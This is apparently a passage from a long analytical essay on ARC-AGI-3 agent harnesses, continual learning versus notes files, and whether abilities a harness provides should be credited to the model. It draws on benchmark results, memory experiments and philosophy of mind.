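Fox and colleagues compared their plain-log harness, which has a prompt of about 30 lines and no sub-agents, with more elaborate ones. Arcgentica has an orchestrator that directs four specialised agents (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver). With Opus 4.6, it scored 39.0%, against 42.4% for the plain log. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes another harness, which uses a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the agent to write and keep updating a simulation of each game. With GPT-5.5, this harness beat the plain log by 4 points, which is close to the margin of error, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. GPT-5.5 had often written such simulations without being instructed to.

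The entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* show a similar pattern, although entrants ran the public games themselves and used different models. A team of six agents with fixed roles scored 38.1% and cost $18,000 to run. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that ARC Prize gave memory and code, scored 5.2%. So memory and code are not enough by themselves, and the score also depends on how the agent uses them and on the model.

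Adding parts to a harness can also make a model perform worse. ARC Prize awarded third place in its June competition to an entry that could generate several candidate moves, score them and switch to cautious play when unsure, but its best run had all of these features turned off. The winning entry, by Tufa Labs, did worse with ready-made tools. Both entries used small open models, which may be easier to confuse with extra instructions, but every added part also takes up context and gives the model another opportunity to make a mistake.

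### Handicaps, tools and solutions

These results mix three quite different effects:

| Effect | Example on the public games | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a handicap | Keeping Sol's reasoning and summarising its history | 13.3% to 38.3% |
| Adding a tool | Letting GPT-5.5 run Python on a log it could already search | 27.2% to 38.3% |
| Supplying the solution | Replaying moves that people made | Up to 100%, without a model |

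Removing a handicap restores something the model has in normal use. The change let Sol keep its own reasoning but gave it no new information about the games, so the earlier low score had understated Sol's ability.

A model with an added tool may be able to do things the model can't do alone. The higher score is real, but it comes from a different test. ARC Prize points out that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a score from PRO-LONG can't fairly be compared with theirs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes what the harness provides from the code an agent writes for itself. In the Strands run, Opus 5 devised and wrote 734 scripts, and the harness provided a place to run them.

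If a harness supplies the solution, the score doesn't measure the model's ability. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a "harness" that replays human moves and, according to its paper, scores 100% on the public games. Subtler help is harder to spot, such as a prompt containing strategies that somebody worked out by playing the games. Harnesses can also expose information by accident, because coding agents have wide access to the computer they run on. Rodionov found that some of his earlier harnesses had left information about the games within the agent's reach.

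The best check on a harness is to run it on tasks its builders have never seen. Before launch, ARC Prize let researchers build harnesses around three games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, and left it at 0% on another, bp35. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game but not the other. That looks more like a useful tool with limits than a set of built-in answers, though ARC Prize took the result as clear evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

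It isn't always clear whether a harness removes a handicap or adds a tool. Giving the agent a full log could count as removing a handicap, since the log contains only what the agent has already seen, but it could equally count as adding a tool, since no human player has a perfect record of 300,000 lines. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and accepts general settings that every developer can use. By that rule, OpenAI's two settings are fair and the Strands result is borderline.

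### Do the gains fade?

Developers have often trained models to do what harnesses used to do. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting older models. OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way. ARC Prize expects developers to build other good general ideas from harnesses into their models too.

The older ARC puzzles show how quickly this can happen. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt got 43% on version 1 with a harness that had a model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle, at a cost of $40,000. By the end of 2025 the best harness result on version 2 was 54%. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2, and it tests both versions without an agent harness, so models no longer need one to score well on these puzzles.

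Astra does some of the same work in the standard harness by keeping its own compact notes. This is presumably one reason it scored 62.7%, while GPT-5.5, which had a similar opportunity to keep notes, scored almost zero.

The ARC-AGI-3 results don't suggest that the gain from a harness declines steadily as models improve. The log helped Fable 5 roughly as much as it helped much weaker models, and retained reasoning helped Astra more than it helped Sol. On a given test, there is little left to gain once a model scores close to 100% without help, but until then a better model may make better use of what the harness provides.

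Training can increase a model's dependence on its harness. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it puts them in a situation that was rare in training. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly optimise some other models, including Claude, for particular harnesses, and that harness code changes much faster than models do. A harness update can change which tools an agent has, or when it ends a task, while the model stays the same. A model trained to suit one harness could lose more performance in an unfamiliar one than an older model would, even if the newer model is better at nearly everything.

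## Can a harness stand in for memory and learning?

Critics who deny that AGI has arrived most often cite models' lack of continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training ends. People learn this way in almost every job. A model with fixed weights has to store anything it learns while working outside those weights.

Suppose the furniture maker's accountant tells the bookkeeping agent in March that a customer's deposit isn't income until the firm delivers the table. In April another deposit arrives. The agent might get it right for any of these reasons:

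- The March conversation is still in the context window, so the model can read the correction there.
- The harness searches its saved files, finds the conversation and puts it back in the context. This is retrieval.
- In March the model wrote itself a note about deposits, or a short program that flags them, and the harness supplies it in April. Researchers call a reusable procedure like this a skill.
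- Someone trained the model further on the correction, so its weights have changed and it needs no reminder.

Recall, retrieval and notes all give the model the lesson as text, and only further training changes the model itself. The methods also fail in different ways. The conversation may no longer fit in the context window, a search for "deposit" can miss a correction about "advance payments", a note can go out of date, and further training can damage unrelated abilities.

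### What a notes file leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues count the ability to store new experience as a basic part of intelligence. In one of their examples, a user asks a system to format a balance sheet to a standard the two discussed earlier in the week. The researchers argue that long context windows and retrieval mask models' lack of this ability by drawing on their skill at handling text that is in front of them. In their view, this approach takes a lot of computation, fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated context, and doesn't combine experiences into a general understanding as human memory does.

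If the workaround succeeded on every task, an employer would have no reason to care what it masked, so the argument depends on there being work where notes and retrieval fail. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, described some. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they stayed at that level. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things, learned what the audience liked and became extremely good.

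Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Knowing how to play is an example of what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words.

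The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Patel's students are all beginners, while a model starts every session with everything it learned in training. The model is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band every night. A page of notes about the band would help that player a lot, but not as much as a year of playing together would.

Patel's essay also contains a partial answer to his own objection. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions improved. He had taught it something about his taste without having to describe it. The model lost the lesson when the session ended, but a harness could save such examples and show them again, which would convey some of what instructions can't. However, six months of examples might not fit in the context window, and a person or program would then have to choose among them.

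Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that people and models differ only in degree. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that further training could do the same for a model, though models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience. He also thought that other weaknesses, such as getting confused, held models back on most useful tasks.

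In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the necessary research. Patel has since moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, after automating AI research.

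He still argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published on November 24, that current models' weak learning abilities limit their productivity. GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics, he says, "but it can't be my video editor". He has changed his forecast of when the gap will close, but that isn't evidence that notes already close it.

### Notes, manuals and Astra's shorthand

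People rely on external memory too. Pilots use checklists, doctors keep patient records, and accountants look up invoices. Companies keep much of what they know in manuals and databases, so it remains available when staff leave. If we excluded knowledge stored outside the head, most professionals would seem much less capable than they are.

But a person with a notebook also has a memory outside it. A bookkeeper may look up a customer's records because she remembers that something odd happened with them last spring. An agent depends on its harness or its own search to bring up the right note. New employees also usually take months to become fully useful, even at firms with excellent manuals.

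Agents have been building collections of skills for several years. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes some earlier systems. Voyager built a library of programs for acting in a simulated world, ExpeL extracted lessons from a practice phase, and Agent Workflow Memory turned successful attempts into reusable procedures. None of these changed the model's weights. One commenter on *AGI is Here* argued that retrieval and summaries "only get you so far", and that it was hard to predict whether a much better solution would take six months or six years. Another replied that agents that update their own notes and skills probably already have a weak form of continual learning, just good enough to count.

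The best example of a fixed model developing a new way of working is the shorthand GPT-6 Astra invented for the games in ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, the entry "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)" links two operations to the positions of the controls that perform them. Other entries recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms, or combined a turn number with the player's position, direction and what it was carrying. In one game, notes made 16 frames apart used the same number for the same mechanism, so the conventions were stable. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

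Astra developed this notation itself, without any change to its weights. That is strong evidence that a fixed model isn't limited to methods somebody supplies. But the standard harness keeps notes only within a single game, so Astra presumably has to invent a similar shorthand again each time. A person would bring a good way of taking notes to the next game and improve it, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether Astra could do that.

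### Learning a database in forty questions

Several experiments in 2026 measured whether agents improve over a series of related tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has tasks in six areas, each with a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only by working there. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column labels are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database's table names and column formats change, so some of what the agent learned is now wrong.

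To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question. They measured the gain as

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $r_{\text{memory}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average scores with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the best possible score. If a system scored 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience, it would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

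The best system managed about that, at 25.4%. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the context window. The table gives the average gains for three of the models:

| Model | Full history | Notepad kept by the model | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code: 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0: 20.2%; Codex: 14.6%; ACE: 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested |

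Mem0 automatically extracts and retrieves memories, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Only Gemini did better with a notepad than with its full history. This supports Patel's complaint about summaries, since a model that writes notes must decide what will matter later and often decides badly. Asawa and colleagues also found that memory systems stored false generalisations, and that models often stuck to early beliefs after feedback had shown those beliefs were wrong.

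The questions were all different, so the gains carried over to new tasks, at least within the same setting. The gains also varied widely between areas. Claude Code gained 65.1% on forecasting sales, but on a task about disease studies the overall leader learned almost nothing, although experts had judged the pattern learnable. These models are older than Astra, which might well do better.

### Memory against training

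If storing experience as text is a poor substitute for changing the weights, a model that trains on its experience should learn more than one that rereads it. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings: fixing problems in a code library, managing files through an app's programming interface, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing database queries.

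For memory, the harness replayed complete records of the model's earlier attempts. For training, it used GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. Each task came up once in a series, and the researchers scored the model before it had learned anything from that task. A high score therefore couldn't come from repeating a known answer. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with memory limited to successful attempts:

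| Setting | Neither | Memory | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| File management | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| **Average** | **28.8%** | **49.4%** | **37.0%** | **51.6%** |

Memory added 20.6 points on average, while training added only 8.2. Adding training to memory raised the average by another 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. But training also helped with three other ways of choosing which attempts to replay, in one case by 6.3 points. A second training method, which taught the model to imitate a version of itself that had extra information, scored 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than no learning.

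This is good evidence against the idea that only weight changes produce useful learning. It is weaker evidence about long jobs, because the series had at most 44 tasks. Training may need more experience before it helps, while a useful record can help on the next task. The result could also differ for a much larger model.

The model with memory worked faster because it no longer had to rediscover how each setting worked, but it also skipped checks it still needed. On the last database task in one series, it submitted its answer without first running a query in all 16 attempts. Adding training brought many of the checks back. When the task was to split an electricity bill among roommates, the model with memory alone read back its payment requests in one of 16 attempts and succeeded in ten. With training as well, it read them back in seven and succeeded in all 16. The researchers chose this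 example to illustrate the pattern, so the average effect is smaller.

People develop the same bad habit when they stop reading the instructions on familiar forms. But a good employee also learns which checks are worth keeping, and in these experiments the model learned this better through training than by rereading its past successes.

### Less effort, but no better results

Most real work has no hidden pattern planted for an agent to find. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks from two existing tests, one after another, with up to 20 assistant tasks or 40 coding tasks in a session. Conversation history and files carried over from one task to the next.

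With experience from earlier tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as they did when every task started afresh, and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average. All three were quicker, producing 20% to 60% less output. GPT-5.4 also became less dependable on the coding tasks. Its average barely changed, but the share of tasks it got right in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

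One reason is that agents reused their own tools without checking them. One agent wrote a program that fetched only the first 130 contacts. The program stayed on disk, so later tasks that reused it could miss the rest without warning. Across 1,574 runs, programs with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for programs that checked they had retrieved everything. Part of this gap may exist because harder tasks led agents to write the worse programs.

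Froger and colleagues found much less benefit from experience than Mirtaheri and colleagues did, although both studies used coding tasks. Model strength probably explains much of the difference. Qwen often ran out of turns before it finished, and familiarity with the code saved turns. Stronger models can usually explore the code from scratch and still finish, so for them that familiarity mainly saves time.

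Keeping everything in the context window isn't a solution either. When Froger and colleagues enlarged it so that coding sessions could hold up to 900,000 tokens of history, the three models scored 4.3 to 15.1 points lower than when they started fresh. Keeping the full history worked best in the shorter experiments by Asawa and colleagues, but it seems to hurt performance as the history grows. An agent that works for months will have to select or summarise its history, which models have been fairly bad at.

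Developers can train models to handle accumulated experience better. Froger and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights inside long sessions of assistant tasks, then tested it on coding sessions. It scored 6.0 points lower in a continuous session than from a fresh start. When the same model was trained on the same kind of data one task at a time, it scored 21.9 points lower. The weights can stay fixed after this training, so some failures of external memory happen because models use it poorly, and those failures don't prove that it can't work.

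### Do skills travel?

Knowledge that helps an agent only in the setting where it was acquired is closer to local familiarity than to general learning. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) tested written skills on 382 workplace tasks from six professions. One round of revising the skills improved overall results by 3.7 to 6.7 points. Some of the 22 skills helped across many tasks and models, while others lost much of their value outside the profession they came from. The skills that worked best for other models were drawn from the work of several models, and the models that used them succeeded on 73.1% of test tasks.

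Written skills therefore have an advantage over both human memory and changed weights because a company can give them to a different model and keep the lessons when it replaces the old one. The modest gains suggest that these skills are more like a manual than like years of practice, though one round of revision is little practice to judge by.

A collection of lessons can also hurt an agent's performance. *PATH-Bench* (2026) gives agents a history of earlier tasks that mostly helps or mostly hurts on the next one, and measures forgetting as well as improvement. A test that included only helpful experience would miss this harm, which can occur at work because nobody sorts the useful lessons from the misleading ones in advance.

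### Why developers don't just keep training

Developers could instead train the model every night on what it did that day. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Three researchers discussed the problem in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates that teach them to copy examples. Training by reward changes the weights less, so it preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge.

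O'Neill also described how the coding company Cursor tests an updated model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. These updates can come much more often than new models usually do, but every customer gets the same version, so the model doesn't learn how one furniture maker handles deposits.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and his former student argue that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so a model has to keep correcting itself. On this view, notes can never be enough, because the understanding the model uses to read them also goes out of date. They have founded a company to build agents that do this, and their case will be much stronger once one of those agents outperforms a good model with a notes file.

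### A year in the same job

None of these experiments had people learning the same job alongside the model, and all were far shorter than the months Patel's editors needed. An experiment could settle the question by testing whether a fixed model with months of notes comes close to a trained person's learning curve on the same job.

An accounting firm could run it by giving the same clients, software and corrections to newly trained bookkeepers and to a fixed model, with and without notes. These invented results show the number of mistakes per 100 entries:

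| | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bookkeeper | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed model without notes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed model with notes | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The model is well ahead after one month, which is about as long as most tests of AI would run. After a year it is behind, having eliminated 37.5% of its original mistakes with the help of its notes, while the bookkeeper has eliminated 90% of hers. In this case notes would help but would be a poor substitute for learning. If the model's mistakes kept falling towards 1 instead, it would be hard to argue that it lacked anything important for this job just because its weights hadn't changed.

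The firm would need to include many cases unlike any in the notes, because otherwise a system could pass just by searching the notes well. It should change a tax rule halfway through the year to see who keeps applying the old one. It should also count the hours that staff spend correcting the notes, because a person who maintains the agent's memory is doing part of the learning for it.

Adding a model that also trains on its own work would help explain a failure. If that model kept improving after the one with notes levelled off, Hendrycks and colleagues would be right that text can't replace stored experience. If both levelled off at the same point, the cause would more likely be the one Greenblatt suspected, that models can't reliably detect when they have done something badly. A model that doesn't detect a mistake can't write down a lesson from it or train on it.

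## Does intelligence gained from a harness belong to the model?

The furniture maker doesn't need to know whether the books are correct because of the model or because of its notes file. This would matter if the firm wanted the same model to answer customers' letters. The model's own abilities would probably carry over, but the accountant's note about deposits would not help. Crediting a model with intelligence therefore means predicting how well it will do on tasks nobody has tried yet, and researchers disagree about which set-up gives the best prediction.

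### Four ways to test one model

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the whole product, including any built-in tools. They point out that the human brain also has separate modules. Their list of cognitive abilities includes tool use, so a test that banned every tool would miss part of what they want to measure. They admit the drawback that the harness then counts towards intelligence, like a calculator handed to a person.

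OpenAI makes the more practical argument that models should be compared using the settings in its own products, because those results best match real use. That makes sense for customers, but a company could deploy a harness that makes the test unfair. If ChatGPT came with a list of solutions to the ARC-AGI-3 games, testing it with that list would match real use exactly but wouldn't show how the model handles an unfamiliar game.

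François Chollet discounts any skill that developers build into a system by hand. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes between handling situations that are new to the system and handling situations that are also new to its developers. A chess program can handle a position it has never encountered, but its developers knew it would play chess. Chollet argues that the success of a hard-coded solution is evidence only of the engineers' intelligence. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, similarly says that if a system has extensive task knowledge that people lack, its score measures "the developer's cleverness".

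At first, ARC Prize applied this idea strictly. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* announced that official scores would use no harness beyond a minimal loop and a short prompt. Since September, ARC Prize has reported one score with a standard harness, to compare models on equal terms, and another with the Provider Adapter, to show how well each model does with its developer's own features. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. According to The Decoder, Chollet said that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but that this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

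A firm choosing bookkeeping software should follow DeepMind and OpenAI and judge the whole product, since that is what it will use. Anyone who wants to know whether a system could do a job nobody prepared it for should apply Chollet's discount. Choosing a measure by its purpose doesn't settle whether an ability gained from a harness belongs to the model.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a mind can include objects outside the body. In the video game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including choosing the button, while imagining it turned takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that thinking,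 so Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same when a player turns it with the button.

Their best-known example is about memory. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They list four features that make the notebook work like a memory, and an agent's notes file can have most of them:

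- **Otto rarely acts without consulting it.** A harness that adds the notes to every call meets this condition easily. If the agent has to decide to search for them, it may not.
- **He can get at the information without difficulty.** This is also true of notes in the context window, but less true of a large archive.
- **He trusts what he reads there.** Models often trust their own records too much, as when mistakes planted in a running total led them to make more.
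- **He consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there.** Nobody knows whether a model does anything consciously, but it can at least write its own notes.

By these standards, an agent that sees its notes on every call has a fairly good claim to know about deposits, but the model does not. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical but has written "51st Street" in his notebook, and they conclude that the twin has a different belief. Similarly, two firms can run agents on identical weights, and only one agent may know how to record a deposit.

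The comparison with Otto is imperfect. Without his notebook, Otto is still a particular man with plans and a past, whereas a model without a harness is a component that thousands of agents can share. Otto also decides what to write down and when to look it up, but a harness can add or delete text without any instruction from the model.

Clark and Chalmers also offer an answer to DeepMind's worry about the calculator. They consider the objection that real thinking uses only abilities we can take anywhere, and reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed. A calculator that someone always carried could count as part of their thinking, but a guidebook that Otto consulted once would be much less likely to give him a lasting belief. On this view, a harness that comes with the model on every job is more likely to count as part of the model's thinking than one built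 for a single test.

But something can be part of a mind without being evidence of intelligence. A pupil who memorises stolen exam answers has them in her own head, but her mark is not evidence of her ability. The first three features of Otto's notebook would also fit a prompt in which a developer had written out the solution to a game. Only the fourth might exclude it, and Clark and Chalmers say that one is open to dispute. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their case into an argument about processing, such as calculations done on a calculator that someone always carries, and an argument about beliefs, such as those in Otto's notebook. Neither argument was meant to measure anyone's intelligence.

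### The man who memorised the rulebook

John Searle's Chinese room raises the same problem. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. According to the "systems reply", the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. The other parts are a ledger of rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols. If a model takes the man's place, these other parts roughly correspond to a harness.

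In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't understand it either, because everything in the system would then be in the man.

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended the systems reply in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He compared the man who has memorised the rules to a computer running an interpreter, which is a program that carries out another program's instructions. An interpreter with no knowledge of chess can run an excellent chess program. So even if the man understands no Chinese, the program he is running might have abilities he lacks.

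Dale Schuurmans came close to building this room when he had a Google model apply one small rule at a time while a separate program stored the tape. With the right tape, that setup could play excellent chess. Most of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the tape, because any model that got the same 29 cases right would play equally well.

In most agents, however, the loop that runs them is short and general, and the model has to work out what to do. One way to check where an agent's ability comes from is to put a much weaker model in the same harness. If the score hardly changes, the ability was mostly in the harness. ARC Prize's replay of human moves is the extreme case because it needs no model. But when an agent needs both a good model and a good harness, there is no exact way to divide the credit, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

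Searle would reply that none of this bears on understanding. He assumed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so better scores wouldn't change his mind. His argument is therefore a poor guide to AGI when AGI is defined by what a system can do. But the memorised rulebook helps with the question of credit, because moving the rules from paper into the man's head doesn't change who worked them out.

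Knowledge about a test makes the test less novel, whether that knowledge is stored in a harness or in the model's weights. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an ARC puzzle, matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so the model had probably learned them in training. A strict version of Chollet's rule would discount such knowledge in the weights as well as in a prompt.

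It is also hard to tell which parts of a system belong to the model. ARC Prize doesn't give models tools in its official tests, but the paper acknowledges that a company's model could be using tools on the company's computers, where testers can't see them. If testers credited a model with everything that runs on the company's computers and nothing that runs on their own, a company could raise its model's measured intelligence by moving the same code from the testers' computers to its own.

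### Four questions about a harness

It makes more sense to ask whether the help is general or specific to the task. Four questions can establish this:

1. Is the harness the same for every task?
2. Did its builders write it before they saw the tasks?
3. Does it contain knowledge about the tasks?
4. Could the model have written it, using only what it learned during the test?

The third question matters most. The first two help outsiders answer it, since a harness that also does bookkeeping, or that predates the games, is unlikely to contain tricks for winning them. The fourth helps decide how much to discount, because supplying something the model would have produced anyway saves work but adds little ability.

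| | Same for every task? | Written before the tasks were seen? | Task knowledge from people? | Could the model have written it? | Who gets the credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Yes, for all the games | No, ARC Prize made both | Almost none | Yes, it is a simple loop | Mostly the model |
| Provider Adapter | Yes, its features also serve other work | Yes, the main features | None | Yes, and it keeps the model's own reasoning | The model, with its normal memory |
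| Game-specific prompt | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, after playing the game | Largely the developer |
| Tools the model builds during a run | No | No | None | It did | The agent, and mainly the model |

The tools in the last row are as specific as the prompt above them, but the model discovered what they contain while playing. Given access to code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs, and ARC Prize found that these sometimes grew into a small software library for a single game. Astra deserves credit for writing those programs but not for being able to run them, because the harness supplied the computer and a complete log of the game.

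Some harnesses are harder to classify. ARC Prize (2026) describes Reki, the entry that came second in its June competition. When Reki's model explores by clicking, fixed rules favour small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons, and stop it from clicking on a kind of object that never responds. These rules don't solve any particular game, but they would not help with unrelated work such as payroll. *ARC-AGI-3* defines task-specific overfitting as preparing a system for the very games in the test, and domain-specific overfitting as preparing it for this type of game in general. Reki's rules fit the second definition.

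Reki's rules might only slightly weaken a claim that the model is skilled at puzzle games. They weaken a claim about general intelligence more, unless the model could have come up with them itself. Researchers could test this by asking the model to write its own clicking rules as it plays, then comparing the scores. Stronger models may need less help of this kind, since GPT-5.5 gained little from a long prompt telling it to simulate the games, which it often did anyway.

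### Which aids should people get?

If a machine has an aid, the people it is compared with should usually have it too, as Burnell and colleagues propose. ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for everyone, so that no test-taker has extra information, strategies or answers. It still considers it fair that people had shortcuts for filling in the answer grid in the earlier ARC tests, because the shortcuts don't help anyone find the answer.

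The four questions also apply to people. A blank sheet of paper is a general aid, and whatever a player writes on it during the game is her own work. If someone hands her a sheet with the rules already on it, her score no longer shows that she can work them out.

Giving people the same object isn't always the right way to make a test equal, though. Sometimes they already have something that does the same job:

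| If the machine has | People should have |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning from earlier moves | Nothing extra, because they remember their own |
| Its notes, word for word | Pencil and paper |
| A searchable log of every board | The same log, in a form they can read |
| A code interpreter | The same, even if few can use it |
| Web search | Web search without AI assistants |
| Hints about the task | The same hints |

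Even the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness makes the comparison with people uneven, because it returns a model's notes exactly as written, while ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad. People's ordinary memory partly makes up for this, but paper might still have saved them some moves, since people did better in the test with hidden tokens when they could see a record of what they had done. ARC Prize could measure the effect by giving paper to half of a new group of testers. If those with paper needed fewer moves, the human baseline would become harder to beat.

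Most adults can't program, so a code interpreter wouldn't help them. Comparing them with an agent that uses one is still fair if the claim is that the agent can do more with a computer than a typical adult can, since knowing how to use a tool is part of the ability. It would be unfair to present the result as a comparison of unaided reasoning.

People with unrestricted internet access can now ask a chatbot, so a researcher who allows such access may be comparing one AI system with people copying answers from another. Blocking AI assistants avoids this but makes the test less like ordinary office work. A study of how well people work with AI could allow the assistants and report the result separately.

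Taking aids away from both the person and the model can also be unfair. A bookkeeper without a calculator can still remember why she started a calculation. Testers who delete a model's reasoning after every step are removing something more like that memory than like the calculator.
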